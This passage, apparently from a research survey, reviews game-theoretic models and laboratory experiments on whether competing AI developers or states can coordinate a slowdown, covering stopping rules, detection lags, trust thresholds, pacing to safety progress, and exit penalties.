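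Much of the disagreement depends on whether early safety research protects later models. If most of it does, Gan's calculation favours the early pause even when late research is three times as productive. If most of it becomes obsolete, an early pause mainly gains time, and Bostrom's late burst matters more. Nobody has measured the lasting benefit of early research or the productivity of late research in units of reduced catastrophe risk.

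The two sides also differ on how fast a pause could begin. Suppose developers want to stop short of a dangerous level halfway up Gan's capability scale, which they would reach in month 15.1 at full speed. If a joint slowdown takes three months to arrange, they must decide by month 12.1, at 30% of the scale, and if it takes six, by month 9.1, at 18%. A test that triggers the decision only near the dangerous level would come too late in both cases.

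Supporters of a late pause can therefore answer part of the objection by doing the most time-consuming preparation early. Nobody has to slow down now to set up inspection rules, agreed tests and legal powers to stop training, and having them ready gives developers more time to wait for better evidence before a pause would come too late. Supporters of an early pause reply that governments and companies rarely make such preparations for a danger they don't yet feel, and that only an actual slowdown would make them do so.

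## What happens when each developer waits for its rival to slow first?

Even conclusive evidence of danger might not start a joint slowdown, because each developer could still wait for its rival to go first. Fudenberg and Koh isolate this delay in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) by modeling two developers who know exactly how dangerous each further step is, so neither has any reason to wait for better evidence.

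Both developers advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A developer's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends only on the leading developer's capability, and a disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. The hazard comes from advancing, so it disappears once both have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

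### The stopping rule

Take a developer whose rival has already stopped. If it stops too, it earns its current profit π forever, which is worth π/ρ at a discount rate of ρ. If it continues for a short time dt, it earns π dt in the meantime and its profit then grows by a proportion a dt, but there is a chance h dt that a disaster takes everything. Continuing and then stopping is therefore worth

π dt + (1 − ρ dt − h dt)(1 + a dt) π/ρ

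For a very short step this equals π/ρ × [1 + (a − h) dt]. The discount rate has cancelled out of the comparison. The developer gains by continuing as long as a is above h, and it stops once

a ≤ h  (11)

In words, it stops when the hazard rate reaches the rate at which further progress raises its profit.

Suppose a year of a developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard rate starts at 0.1 a year and grows at 40% a year. It reaches 0.5 after 4.0 years, which is when a developer would stop if its rival had already stopped. By then there is a 63% chance that a disaster has already happened. Developers accept this much danger because each counts only its own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

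The two developers would do better if they could commit to stopping together earlier. When both advance, each gains 0.5 from its own progress but loses 0.25 to its rival's, so continuing to race raises each developer's profits at a rate of only 0.25. The hazard passes that level after 2.3 years, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is 31%. Competition therefore adds 1.7 years to the race and doubles the risk, even though both developers have perfect information.

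### Why developers that see each other stop in time

Suppose each developer sees at once when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium then carries the race past the point given by (11), which is year 4.0 in the example. The proof works backwards from the last developer still racing:

1. If one developer has stopped by year 4.0, the other stops then as well, because the hazard now outweighs its gain from continuing.
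2. If both are still racing in year 4.0, each knows that its own stop would make its rival stop immediately. It can therefore bring about a joint stop by itself.
3. Racing on is worth at most what a developer would earn by advancing while its rival stood still. By (11), even that is worth less than stopping, so both stop.

The same argument covers more than two developers, since each one that stops knows that the others will see it and stop in turn.

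In the repeated regime change game, it was always an equilibrium for nobody to slow after a failed attempt, because no developer could affect the outcome alone. In this game, one developer's stop changes what its rival does. That difference matters for the few companies at the AI frontier, but the result also depends on stops being permanent and immediately visible.

Being able to see what the other is doing doesn't help the developers stop in year 2.3. If one stopped then, the other would still gain by continuing until year 4.0. The one that stopped would lose profit without reducing the danger, so each keeps going.

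The outcome is less definite when a developer gains more from its own progress if its rival is close behind. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, developers split a prize according to their relative capabilities. With a hazard rate that starts at 0.2 and grows at 40% per unit of time, a developer without a serious rival would stop at about time 1.9, while two evenly matched developers could continue until about 3.5. Every equilibrium ends the race between these times. Either both developers stop together at the later time, or they stop separately, both before then.

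### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose that when one developer stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the rival can't tell whether the other developer has stopped or is still racing. Meanwhile, the developer that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example keeps the profit rates at 0.5 and 0.25, with a discount rate of 0.1 and a fixed hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Stopping together immediately is worth 10 years of current profit to each developer. Racing until disaster is worth 1.18 years, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74.

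If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a developer that stops can't expect its rival to find out in time. With b for the rate at which a rival's progress lowers profit, this happens when news of a stop arrives at a rate below

ω̄ = ρa / (h − a + b)  (12)

In the example, ω̄ is 1/15 per year, so racing forever is possible only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. At that threshold, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing the stop before a disaster, but stopping is still as good as racing because a joint stop is worth so much more. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, racing forever is possible once the average delay exceeds 2.3 years. Even when detection is slower than this, there are also equilibria in which both developers stop.

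Faster detection rules out endless racing in this example, but it gives each developer a reason to stop second. If news takes a month to arrive on average, stopping first is worth 9.06 years of profit, while stopping after learning that the rival has stopped is worth 9.60, because the second developer gains ground during the delay. In their August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh describe a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other gives up first.

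Neither developer gains by waiting long, because going second is worth only 0.54 years of profit more than going first, while each month in which both keep racing costs them about 0.6 years of profit. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the expected delay past the stopping point is at most roughly proportional to the detection lag. In the example, their upper limit is about five months for an average lag of one week and about two weeks for a lag of one day. Racing for five more months at this hazard rate carries a one-in-three chance of disaster, although the actual delay could be much shorter.

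For AI companies, the relevant lag is the time a rival needs to confirm that large training runs have stopped, which could be months.

### When a rival might never stop

So far each developer has been certain that its rival would stop in response. Fudenberg and Koh next let each developer suspect that the other might never stop, whatever it sees. They call such a developer a "crazy type". Trust is the probability that the rival is not a crazy type.

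A developer that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74 years of profit instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. It must weigh this loss against what it gains if the rival can be trusted, and that gain depends on how the two try to stop.

A developer could slow first and hope its rival follows. If the rival will follow and the average detection lag is one month, slowing first is worth 9.06, which is 7.89 more than racing forever. The developer needs only 5% trust in its rival for slowing first to be worth the risk.

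The other possibility is that both are due to stop on a known date. Each can then keep racing past the date until it confirms that the other has stopped. A developer that waits gets 9.60 if its rival did stop, only 0.40 less than if it had stopped on time, and avoids losing 0.44 if its rival never stops. It therefore needs at least 52% trust that its rival will stop before it will stop on the date itself.

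The next table gives both requirements for other detection lags in the same example.

| Average time to notice a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

With a two-year lag, the outcome depends on which of three ranges trust falls in. If trust is below 9%, both developers race until disaster in every equilibrium, even if both are willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together immediately and never stopping are both equilibria. Each developer will stop on a common date if it expects the other to, but neither will stop first.

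Above 17% trust, never stopping is no longer an equilibrium, because a developer would go first if it expected its rival to wait forever. Two willing developers may still never stop, since each may hold out for the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that the chance of this is at most the square of the required odds divided by the actual odds. At 50% trust, the actual odds are 1 and the required odds are 0.21, so the chance is at most 4.4%.

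### Why faster detection can first do harm

Faster detection lowers the trust a developer needs to stop first, because a rival willing to follow will do so sooner. It also reduces the loss from waiting for confirmation, which raises the trust needed to stop together.

Better monitoring can remove one way for developers to stop before it makes another possible. Suppose trust is 8.3%. If a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to notice, developers can stop together on a common date. If it takes less time, each would rather wait and check that its rival has stopped, so that equilibrium disappears. Going first becomes worthwhile only when a stop can be noticed within about seven months. Between these two thresholds, neither developer has enough trust to go first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.

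This weakens the case for a common starting date, because a company could delay its own slowdown by a few weeks to see whether the others had slowed. If monitoring is fast, the company would lose little by waiting. A slowdown in which one company visibly goes first may then require less trust than one in which all start together.

The trust requirements are low because the danger in the example is extreme. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, a developer needs 27% trust to stop first even if its rival sees the stop immediately. It needs 30% if the rival takes an average of one month to see it, and 58% if the rival takes a year.

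Trust also affects only developers that are willing to stop. If each developer has a 50% chance of being one that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two is, and in this example one such developer is enough to make disaster certain. A company could rationally refuse to stop because it thinks the danger is small, or because its owners would lose everything if it did. Fudenberg and Koh's result depends only on the rival believing that nothing will make the company stop, whatever the reason.

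### When stopping doesn't end the danger

All these results assume that danger disappears when both developers stop. Models already in use might remain dangerous, as in Gan's state hazard. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which the hazard stays at the highest level reached. A developer then bears the current hazard whether it stops or not, and only a further increase counts against continuing. If h′ is the speed at which the hazard rises, the stopping condition becomes

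a ≤ h′ / (ρ + h)  (13)

In the earlier example with a rising hazard, h′ is 0.4h, so the right side is always below 0.4. The left side is 0.5, so the developers never stop, however dangerous the technology becomes. If h′ stays the same, a higher hazard makes stopping less attractive, because developers that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect.

A slowdown in such a world would need some chance of making existing systems safer. It might also have to be temporary, whereas *Racing to Ruin* treats every stop as permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on the race no longer applies if developers can resume. The threat of resuming could sustain an early slowdown, but it could also keep a race going past the limit.

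### Pacing development to match safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released in September 2026, the same two economists let developers choose any speed and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed below the developers' maximum. There is danger whenever the more capable developer is above the threshold, and none otherwise. The hazard may grow with the distance between them, and a pause removes it only once the threshold has caught up.

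Each developer can race at full speed or pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety does. Suppose safety advances at half the developers' maximum speed. A year of full-speed progress raises a developer's own profit at a rate of 0.2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.1. Slowing to the pace of safety therefore costs a developer 0.1 of its profit growth. If its rival also slows, it regains 0.05, so a joint slowdown costs each of them only 0.05. These two costs separate three regions.

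| Effective hazard per year | Possible outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing, but no lasting pacing | Even a joint slowdown costs more than the danger it avoids |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing or pacing | A joint slowdown pays, but slowing against a rival that always races doesn't |
| Above 0.10 | Pacing, but no permanent racing | A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival always races |

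The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise over time. The table covers equilibria in which developers respond only to current capabilities and the current state of safety.

The paper illustrates the middle region with a leader exactly at the safety threshold. If one unit of time is ten years, the example has the profit rates above, a discount rate of 0.3 a year, an effective hazard of 0.09 a year and a rival one year of full-speed work behind. The leader can slow to the pace of safety until its rival catches up two years later.

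If the rival catches up and both developers then race, the leader's slowdown is worth 3.40 years of its current profit, less than the 3.45 it would have earned by racing from the start. If both pace themselves after the rival catches up, the slowdown is worth 3.70. The leader should therefore slow if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace itself later. Both equilibria exist because expecting the rival to race and expecting it to pace itself can each be self-fulfilling.

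In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races until it catches up. A rival that keeps racing after the leader slows may therefore still be cooperating. But a leading AI company might find it hard to tell whether its rival intends only to catch up or to overtake it.

A slowdown can also come too late in this model. Suppose the hazard is 0.09 a year at any distance above the threshold, and the two developers are level. If they race for more than about 15 months past the threshold, they would rather keep racing forever than wait for safety to catch up. This is true even in the pacing equilibrium, and even though both know exactly where the threshold is.

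Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because developers give up less speed. If safety moved at 80% of developers' maximum speed instead of 50%, the two boundaries would fall from 0.05 and 0.10 to 0.02 and 0.04. At a constant hazard of 0.06, where two outcomes were possible before, permanent racing would become impossible. The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises with distance, because faster safety progress also keeps a race closer to the threshold for longer. In that case, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety moves almost as fast as the developers.

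The assumption that safety advances at its own fixed speed is convenient but questionable. The racing companies do much of the safety research, and a slowdown could give that research more resources or deprive it of stronger models to study.

### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies often use new models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its game in which a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A developer that secretly speeds up can use the whole lag to build a lead that its rival's response can't undo.

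If the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, pacing cannot be sustained, however short the lag. If it is above the upper boundary, pacing can survive any lag. If it is between the two and never exceeds the upper boundary, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. The next table gives that maximum for the same profit rates and discount rate, with safety again at half speed and a constant hazard above the threshold.

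| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 0.055 | 5 months |
| 0.06 | 11 months |
| 0.07 | 2 years |
| 0.09 | 6 years |

At a hazard close to the lower boundary, developers gain little from pacing, and a few months of secrecy are enough to make cheating worthwhile. At higher hazards, a secret lead is worth less because a disaster is more likely to end it. Outside evaluators who reported internal progress before deployment could shorten the delay before rivals detect cheating.

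Earlier disclosure doesn't guarantee pacing in this model, since joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. *Racing to Ruin* finds that faster detection can do harm when developers doubt whether their rivals would ever stop. Developers in the present model have no such doubts, and when they pace themselves, they do so because they expect any departure to restart the race. Disclosure therefore helps most clearly when companies already believe that their rivals want to cooperate.

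### A one-shot comparison

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026) finds a similar middle region, although its two states choose only once. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it builds, and losing control harms both states.

In the version of the model with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, two equally capable states can sustain a joint pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Racing is also an equilibrium until the harm reaches 8.9 times the benefit, and the paper calls the range between these two thresholds "Trust". Doubling the uncertainty parameter lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to help a state win.

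When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses and the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it. A leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* may also wait while its rival races, but the two can then pace themselves together. In a game with only one decision, a leader that waits cannot benefit from later cooperation.

In the model, neither state can delay its choice to see what the other does, so the model cannot produce a standoff in which each waits for the other to stop first. The paper lists a dynamic version as a possible extension and suggests that states might pause only until the gain from more safety falls below the gain from getting ahead of a rival.

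### Delay from rivals and delay from unclear evidence

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers assume that the hazard function is common knowledge. Developers can be unsure only about whether their rival has stopped, would stop or is secretly advancing, whereas in a global game they are unsure about the underlying situation. The papers therefore show how long developers might delay slowing down because of their rivals alone.

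AI companies face both problems at once, and unclear evidence can make them wait longer for their rivals. In the first example, stops are immediately visible and the danger ends when both developers stop. Suppose that one developer in that example believes the hazard is 1.5 times its true level, the other believes it is two-thirds of its true level, and each knows the other's view. Fudenberg and Koh don't study this case, but their stopping rule can be applied to it.

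The more worried developer would be ready to stop after 3.0 years and the less worried one after 5.0. Stopping alone at 3.0 years would not make the more worried developer any safer, because its rival would keep advancing the frontier for two more years. It therefore races until its rival is ready. Both stop at 5.0 years, when the true chance that a disaster has already happened is 80%.

If the two developers agreed on the true hazard, they would stop in year 4.0, so better shared evidence would bring the stop forward by one year in this example. Both would prefer to stop in year 2.3, but that would still require a commitment that neither can make alone.

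## Can a slowdown last while the evidence keeps changing?

A joint slowdown can fail after it begins, because companies can resume training and will have occasion to reconsider as new evidence keeps arriving. Each company has to judge whether the slowdown is still worthwhile and whether its rivals, who see different evidence, will reach the same conclusion.

### How the future holds a slowdown together

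Suppose two developers have both slowed down. In each period, each developer either stays in the slowdown or exits by returning to full speed, and the first exit restarts the race for good. The table gives a developer's payoffs relative to the payoff from racing, which is set to 0.

| A developer's payoff | The other stays | The other exits |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | w + δV | w − C |
| It exits | b | 0 |

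Here w is the value of one period of slowdown, and this value changes with the evidence. A developer gains b if it exits while its rival stays, and suffers damage C if it stays while its rival exits. V is the value of reaching the next period with the slowdown intact, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one.

If both developers know w, each is willing to stay when it expects the other to stay, provided that

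w + δV ≥ b  (14)

If w averages 1.5, b is 1 and δ is 0.7, a slowdown that never ended would be worth 1.5/(1 − 0.7) = 5 to each developer. The developers could then stay in the slowdown even in a period when slowing gave each of them −2, because staying would be worth −2 + 0.7 × 5 = 1.5, more than the 1 from exiting.

Economists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. Players who care enough about the future can sustain efficient cooperation, but they can usually also sustain many worse outcomes. In this game, exiting together is also an equilibrium whenever w is at most C, since neither developer wants to be the only one to stay.

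### The fear of being left alone

*Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) adds private signals to games of this kind. In every period, w takes a new value, independent of the last, and each developer sees it with its own small error. Developers see each other's actions, so their only private information is their reading of w.

An earlier version of the work, in Chassang (2007), *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, contains a partnership game with the payoffs in the table. As in the one-shot game with very small errors, a developer exactly at its cutoff considers its rival equally likely to stay or exit. It therefore stays if

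w + δV − b ≥ C − w  (15)

The left side is what a developer would give up by exiting while its rival stays, and the right side is what it would lose by staying while its rival exits. Condition (14) doesn't contain C, so under full knowledge the best equilibrium doesn't depend on how badly a developer would fare if it stayed alone. But with private signals, a larger C makes a slowdown harder to sustain.

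The next table shows by how much. It uses the values from Chassang's simulation, restated relative to racing, and w varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. V is calculated to be consistent with the cutoff, because a slowdown that is likely to end soon is worth less.

| Damage from being left alone (C) | Developers stay if w is above | Chance that the slowdown ends in each period |
|---|---|---|
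| 2 | −0.07 | 6% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 37% |
| 4 | 2.22 | 77% |

If both developers knew w exactly, then in the best equilibrium for each of the three cases, they would exit only when w fell below about −2.5. This would happen about three times in 100,000 periods.

A single reassuring signal can end the slowdown. Suppose C is 3 and new measurements suggest that AI is speeding up research less than the developers feared, so that w is 1.1 this period. Staying together would still be worth 2.74 to each developer, compared with 0 if they race. But both observe a value near 1.1, below the cutoff of 1.18, and both exit because a developer that stayed alone would lose 1.9. They exit even though neither thinks the slowdown has become a bad idea and both expect w to return to 1.5 on average next period.

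Alarming evidence could have the same effect if it showed that a company outside the slowdown was catching up, because that would also lower w. Real evidence also tends to persist, so a bad reading this month would probably make developers more pessimistic about later months, reducing V just when they needed a reason to stay.

*Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (Murto and Välimäki, 2010) models players whose payoffs are uncertain but related, and who learn from their own experience and from one another's exits. The players stay longer than they would if they couldn't watch the others, then leave in waves at random times. By analogy, a slowdown among several companies could look stable for months and then collapse within days of the first departure.

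Condition (15) contains two motives for exiting, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, call predatory and preemptive. A country has a predatory motive to attack if it gains from surprising a peaceful rival, and a preemptive motive if it fears being surprised. The paper finds that larger weapon stocks always deter war when both sides have complete information, but can make peace easier or harder to keep when each side is unsure what the other will do.

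Idle data centres could play a similar role in an AI slowdown. A company with spare computing power would recover faster if its rival resumed first, which lowers C, but it would also gain more by resuming first, which raises b. The cutoff that follows from (15) is (b + C − δV)/2, so spare computing power on both sides helps only if it lowers C by more than it raises b.

Poorer companies may find a slowdown harder to keep. In another application, Chassang compares pairs of players with different incomes and finds that, under common assumptions about attitudes to risk, wealth makes cooperation harder when everyone has full information. But when players fear being left alone and would lose enough if that happened, wealth makes cooperation easier, because poor players can't risk relying on a partner who might leave.

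### Why precise signals leave several outcomes

For any given V, condition (15) allows only one outcome in each period. But V depends on what the developers will do in later periods, and more than one expectation about that can be self-fulfilling.

Suppose w varies around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and C is again 3. If the developers expect the slowdown to last, V is about 5 and the cutoff is 0.25, so w almost never falls low enough to end it. If they expect it to collapse, V is close to 0 and the cutoff is about 2, so they exit in the first period more than 99% of the time. A third, unstable equilibrium lies between these two.

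These equilibria remain however small the errors in the private signals become. The number of equilibria depends more on how much w varies. With a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier table, there is only one, and Chassang proves that enough variation always leaves only one as the errors vanish. When w varies a lot, many periods are good or bad enough to determine the developers' choice regardless of what they expect to happen later.

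Two slowdowns with the same participants, payoffs and evidence could therefore last for very different lengths of time. If w is fairly steady and companies think the slowdown will likely end at the first review, that expectation will probably cause it to end then.

### Learning separately and coordinating together

A company that leaves a slowdown and resumes training could slow down again later. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) shows how two players in this position can recover from their mistakes without sharing their evidence.

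In AI terms, a joint slowdown is either worthwhile or not, and this never changes. In each period, each developer chooses to slow or race. Slowing always subtracts c from its payoff, and adds 1 if the slowdown is worthwhile and its rival slows too. Racing gives it 0. Each developer gets a new private signal every period, whatever it does, and sees whether its rival slowed. The developers don't observe their payoffs and can't talk to each other.

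Each developer eventually learns the truth from its own signals, but it can't infer from them what its rival believes today. In a one-period game, a developer slows if pq is at least c, where p is its belief that the slowdown is worthwhile and q is the chance that its rival slows if it is. With c = 0.4, even a developer that is 90% sure the slowdown is worthwhile needs q to be at least about 0.44. It may be lower if the rival has had a run of misleading signals or suspects that the developer has.

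Repetition adds another difficulty. If one failure to slow ended cooperation forever, developers would have a strong reason to slow, but one unlucky run of signals would ruin a worthwhile slowdown. If they forgave every failure at once, a developer could skip a period to see what its rival did. Basu and colleagues solve this with alternating phases:

1. Both developers race for a fixed time and gather evidence.
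2. Each then slows if its belief that the slowdown is worthwhile is above a cutoff.
3. If both slow, they continue in the next period under the same rule.
4. As soon as one doesn't slow, both race for a "cool-off phase" whose length they know in advance, and then try again.

Basu and colleagues prove that, however impatient the developers are, there are equilibria of this kind in which they eventually settle on the right choice, slowing forever if the slowdown is worthwhile and racing forever if it isn't. If they are patient enough, they also do almost as well as if they had known the truth from the start. Never slowing is also an equilibrium, even though both developers still learn the truth and become nearly certain that the other has too.

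The cool-off phases in the proof must be long enough that a developer does not gain by skipping a slowdown to watch its rival. With c = 0.4 and a next period that counts 90% as much as the current one, the proof's conditions require at least 41 periods. Each phase must also be long enough for new signals to outweigh the worst run of signals a developer could have had. If each signal is right two-thirds of the time, a developer needs about 30 further signals on average to cancel out ten misleading ones in a row.

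Shorter cool-offs might work, although the theorem doesn't cover them. If a period is a month, 41 periods would mean almost three and a half years of racing after one failed attempt, and it could be too late for an AI slowdown long before then. The value of slowing will also change if AI systems become more dangerous during each cool-off.

Unlike these players, AI companies can show each other their evidence. Basu and colleagues say the problem they study would be trivial if the players could communicate. But in their game, a player that races gains nothing when the other slows, so unlike a racing AI company, it has no motive to exaggerate.

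### When a right to leave helps

Companies might join a slowdown more readily if they could leave when the evidence changed. But knowing that their rivals could also leave might make them less willing to join. Kováč and Steiner (2013), in *Reversibility in Dynamic Coordination Problems*, work out which effect is stronger.

Kováč and Steiner compare two versions of a game in which many players can join a two-stage project. In the first, players decide whether to join the first stage, receive additional private information, and can then stay for the second stage or exit. In the second, everyone who joins must stay to the end.

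A right to leave helps coordination when there are forward spillovers, meaning that the payoff from the second stage depends on how many players took part in the first. It harms coordination when there are backward spillovers, meaning that the payoff from the first stage depends on how many players remain in the second. It makes no difference if there are no spillovers between the stages.

The right to leave a slowdown after its first stage makes joining more attractive if safety research from that stage makes the second more valuable. If 60% of developers join and 40% stay for the second stage, those who stay benefit from the first-stage work of the 20% who left. Without a right to leave, 40% participation in the second stage would mean that only 40% had taken part in the first. A borderline developer takes this difference into account when deciding whether to join.

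Now suppose the first stage yields a payoff only if enough developers stay in the slowdown until new inspection powers take effect. If 60% join but only 40% stay, the payoff depends on that 40%, whereas all 60% would have stayed if nobody could leave. The right to leave therefore makes joining less attractive, and some slowdowns fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

Kováč and Steiner show that a right to delay joining has the opposite effects. This fits Dasgupta's finding that the option to wait can help coordination, since early movers in his model benefit from those who join later.

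A right to leave can matter even if almost nobody uses it. Kováč and Steiner find that, in the limit of precise signals and under a simple condition, players practically never exit after joining, but in many cases the option to exit changes whether they join. So even if no company ever used the exit clause in a slowdown agreement, without the clause the agreement might have failed or might have attracted more companies.

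An AI slowdown would probably have spillovers in both directions. A short pause to develop shared tests would produce something useful even if some companies left afterwards, so letting them leave freely could help it. A pause meant to last until a particular safeguard is ready achieves little if it ends early, so it is better suited to commitments that are hard to break. The model assumes many small players, so it again fits only loosely with four or five large companies.

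A penalty for leaving can also make a slowdown last longer once it has begun. In the earlier example with C = 3 and a standard deviation of 1, suppose any developer that exits pays a fine of 0.5, even if both exit together. The chance that the slowdown ends in a given period then falls from 37% to about 6%. The slowdown's value to each developer rises from 2.3 to 4.3, even after counting the fines they expect to pay, so in this case the fine would make them more willing to join.

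Reducing C from 3 to 2, perhaps by requiring companies to give notice before they resume, would have nearly the same effect. The fine can be half as large as the reduction in C because a developer pays the fine whatever its rival does, but suffers C only if its rival exits.

These benefits depend on bad periods being temporary. If evidence showed that the danger was permanently gone, a fine would keep companies in a pointless slowdown or make them pay to end it. An agreement could avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would let everyone leave together without a fine.

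### If one developer could win for good

Critics of a pause object that repeated-game reasoning doesn't apply to AI. In a repeated game, cooperation lasts because a player that cheats today suffers for it later, but a developer that reached a self-reinforcing lead might never have to face its rivals again. If it could reach that lead in secret, its rivals would find out too late to respond.

Players can still cooperate when the first exit ends the game for good, as it does in Chassang's model. In a related model of defensive weapons, Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that any attack leads to permanent conflict. With complete information, peace can hold if maintaining it is worth more than the gain from a surprise attack.

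Cooperation does not require a positive chance that the game will go on forever, though some critics also argue that it does. Suppose w stays very close to 1.5, with C = 3 and the other values as before, and that in each period an outside event may end the slowdown and leave both developers level. By condition (15), they can keep the slowdown going as long as the chance of such an event is no more than about 43% per period, even though a constant chance of ending in each period makes the slowdown certain to end eventually.

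A known end date is more dangerous. In the last period before a decisive win becomes possible, the developers have no future slowdown to protect, so V is 0 and the cutoff rises to 2. Since w is about 1.5, below the cutoff, both exit. They can foresee this one period earlier, so V is 0 then too, and they exit then instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so both exit in the first. If they knew w exactly, they could stay until the end, because 1.5 is more than the 1 they gain by exiting.

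The objection is most convincing when a developer can choose to end the game by winning. Suppose that, relative to an open race, a slowdown is worth 5 to each developer, a decisive win is worth 50 and losing to a rival is worth −30. A secret advance leads to a decisive win with probability s. Otherwise the rival notices in time and the open race resumes.

A developer that is sure its rival will stay compares 5 with 50s, so it stays if s is at most 10%. A developer that is unsure also has to consider that its rival may win. With these payoffs, condition (15) becomes 5 − 50s ≥ 30s, which lowers the limit to about 6%.

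The winner could also lose control of the system it built. If there is a 30% chance of this, and the winner then loses 60 instead of gaining 50, an attempt that reaches the decisive point is worth only 17 on average.

| | Highest s if the rival is sure to stay | Highest s if the rival might exit |
|---|---|---|
| The winner always keeps control | 10% | 6% |
| The winner has a 30% chance of losing control | 29% | 11% |

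The objection therefore holds only if a secret attempt at a decisive win is likely enough to succeed and the developer values the win highly even after accounting for the danger to itself. A company confident that it could control its system would be harder to keep in a slowdown than one that shared its rivals' fears.

Imperfect detection can still change the outcome. Suppose half of all undetected attempts would succeed. Inspectors would then need to catch about 79% of attempts in time to keep s below the 11% in the table. That is much more than the 32% in Gan's example of a pause between two countries, because a decisive win is worth much more here.

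The possibility of permanent victory also weakens cooperation by making a government's reputation for punishing violations less of a deterrent. A rival that expects to win before any punishment arrives has little reason to care about that reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) shows that when players' actions can end a game permanently, reputation can become useless even to a patient player whose actions everyone sees perfectly, although it also identifies conditions under which reputation keeps its full value.

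Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret can favour staying in a slowdown if a disaster would be worse than losing the race. A developer that stays might lose everything to a cheating rival, but one that races might cause a disaster that the slowdown would have prevented. Critics sometimes argue that a cautious developer should follow this rule because nobody can estimate s, and they take it to favour racing, but the rule has to count the worst regret from both actions.

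Much then depends on what a decisive advance would require, because inspectors can find large data centres more easily than they can judge what researchers have learned. An advance that needed a huge training run would be fairly easy to detect in time, but one that came from a better algorithm on existing chips might not be.

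## How do people behave in laboratory versions of these games?

The models assume that developers work out what their rivals will do and respond as well as they can. Economists have tested that assumption by having volunteers play coordination games for small sums of money. The results can show how people behave without confirming the theory, because the same behaviour may fit several equilibria or a simple rule of thumb.

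### A second attempt after a failure

Shurchkov (2008) tested the two-period version of the learning model. Fifteen participants decided whether to attack a status quo, as developers in the AI version decide whether to slow down. If the first attack failed, the participants could attack again, in some cases with a new and more precise private signal.

In the first stage, participants attacked more than the equilibrium predicts. They also reported how many of the other 14 participants they expected to attack, and these expectations were too high as well. Shurchkov attributes the extra attacks to these expectations rather than to a preference for attacking. Such optimism can be partly self-fulfilling, because participants who expect many others to attack have a good reason to attack too.

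The evidence on expectations is weaker than the evidence on attacks. Participants earned nothing for accurate guesses, and someone who had already decided to attack might have reported high expectations to justify the decision. However, participants' reports closely matched their actions.

Raising the cost of attacking reduced attacks less than one might expect. The experiment used costs of 20, 50 and 60, on a scale where a coordinated attack could topple any status quo with a strength between 0 and 100. Attacks were clearly smaller at a cost of 60 than at 20, but did not differ significantly between 20 and 50 or between 50 and 60. Participants still responded in the predicted direction, and attacked strong status quos less often than weak ones.

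After a failed attack, participants became less willing to try again. In theory, nobody attacks again if participants learn only that the status quo survived. The fall in attacks supports the direction of that prediction but doesn't show that participants played the equilibrium. Few rounds reached the second stage, so participants had little practice at it.

More precise information after a failure made participants more willing to attack again. Participants started with a common belief that the status quo was strong, so the model allowed a second attack at that point but didn't predict the renewed attacks that Shurchkov observed. A participant who ignored the first failure and attacked after any encouraging new signal could produce a similar pattern.

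Excess optimism would make the first attempt at an AI slowdown more likely to succeed, but it would also make a failure more discouraging, because the failure would rule out more of the races that are easy to stop. In the earlier worked example, the first attempt would have ended any race up to 0.30, and after it fails, another becomes possible at a precision of about 36. Suppose instead that optimistic developers would have ended any race up to 0.45, and everyone knows this. By equation (5), another attempt would then require a precision of about 200, which means between five and six times as much evidence.

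### An announcement that contains no information

*Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* (Shurchkov, 2016) reports a later experiment that used the same kind of two-stage game but added an announcement by an outsider who knew nothing about the strength of the status quo. An announcement that everyone hears can change what people expect of one another, even if it gives them no new information about the status quo.

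Shurchkov found that the announcement significantly changed the probability of a successful attack when the theory allowed several equilibria, but found no effect when the theory predicted only one. Participants' beliefs about one another again appeared to explain the difference.

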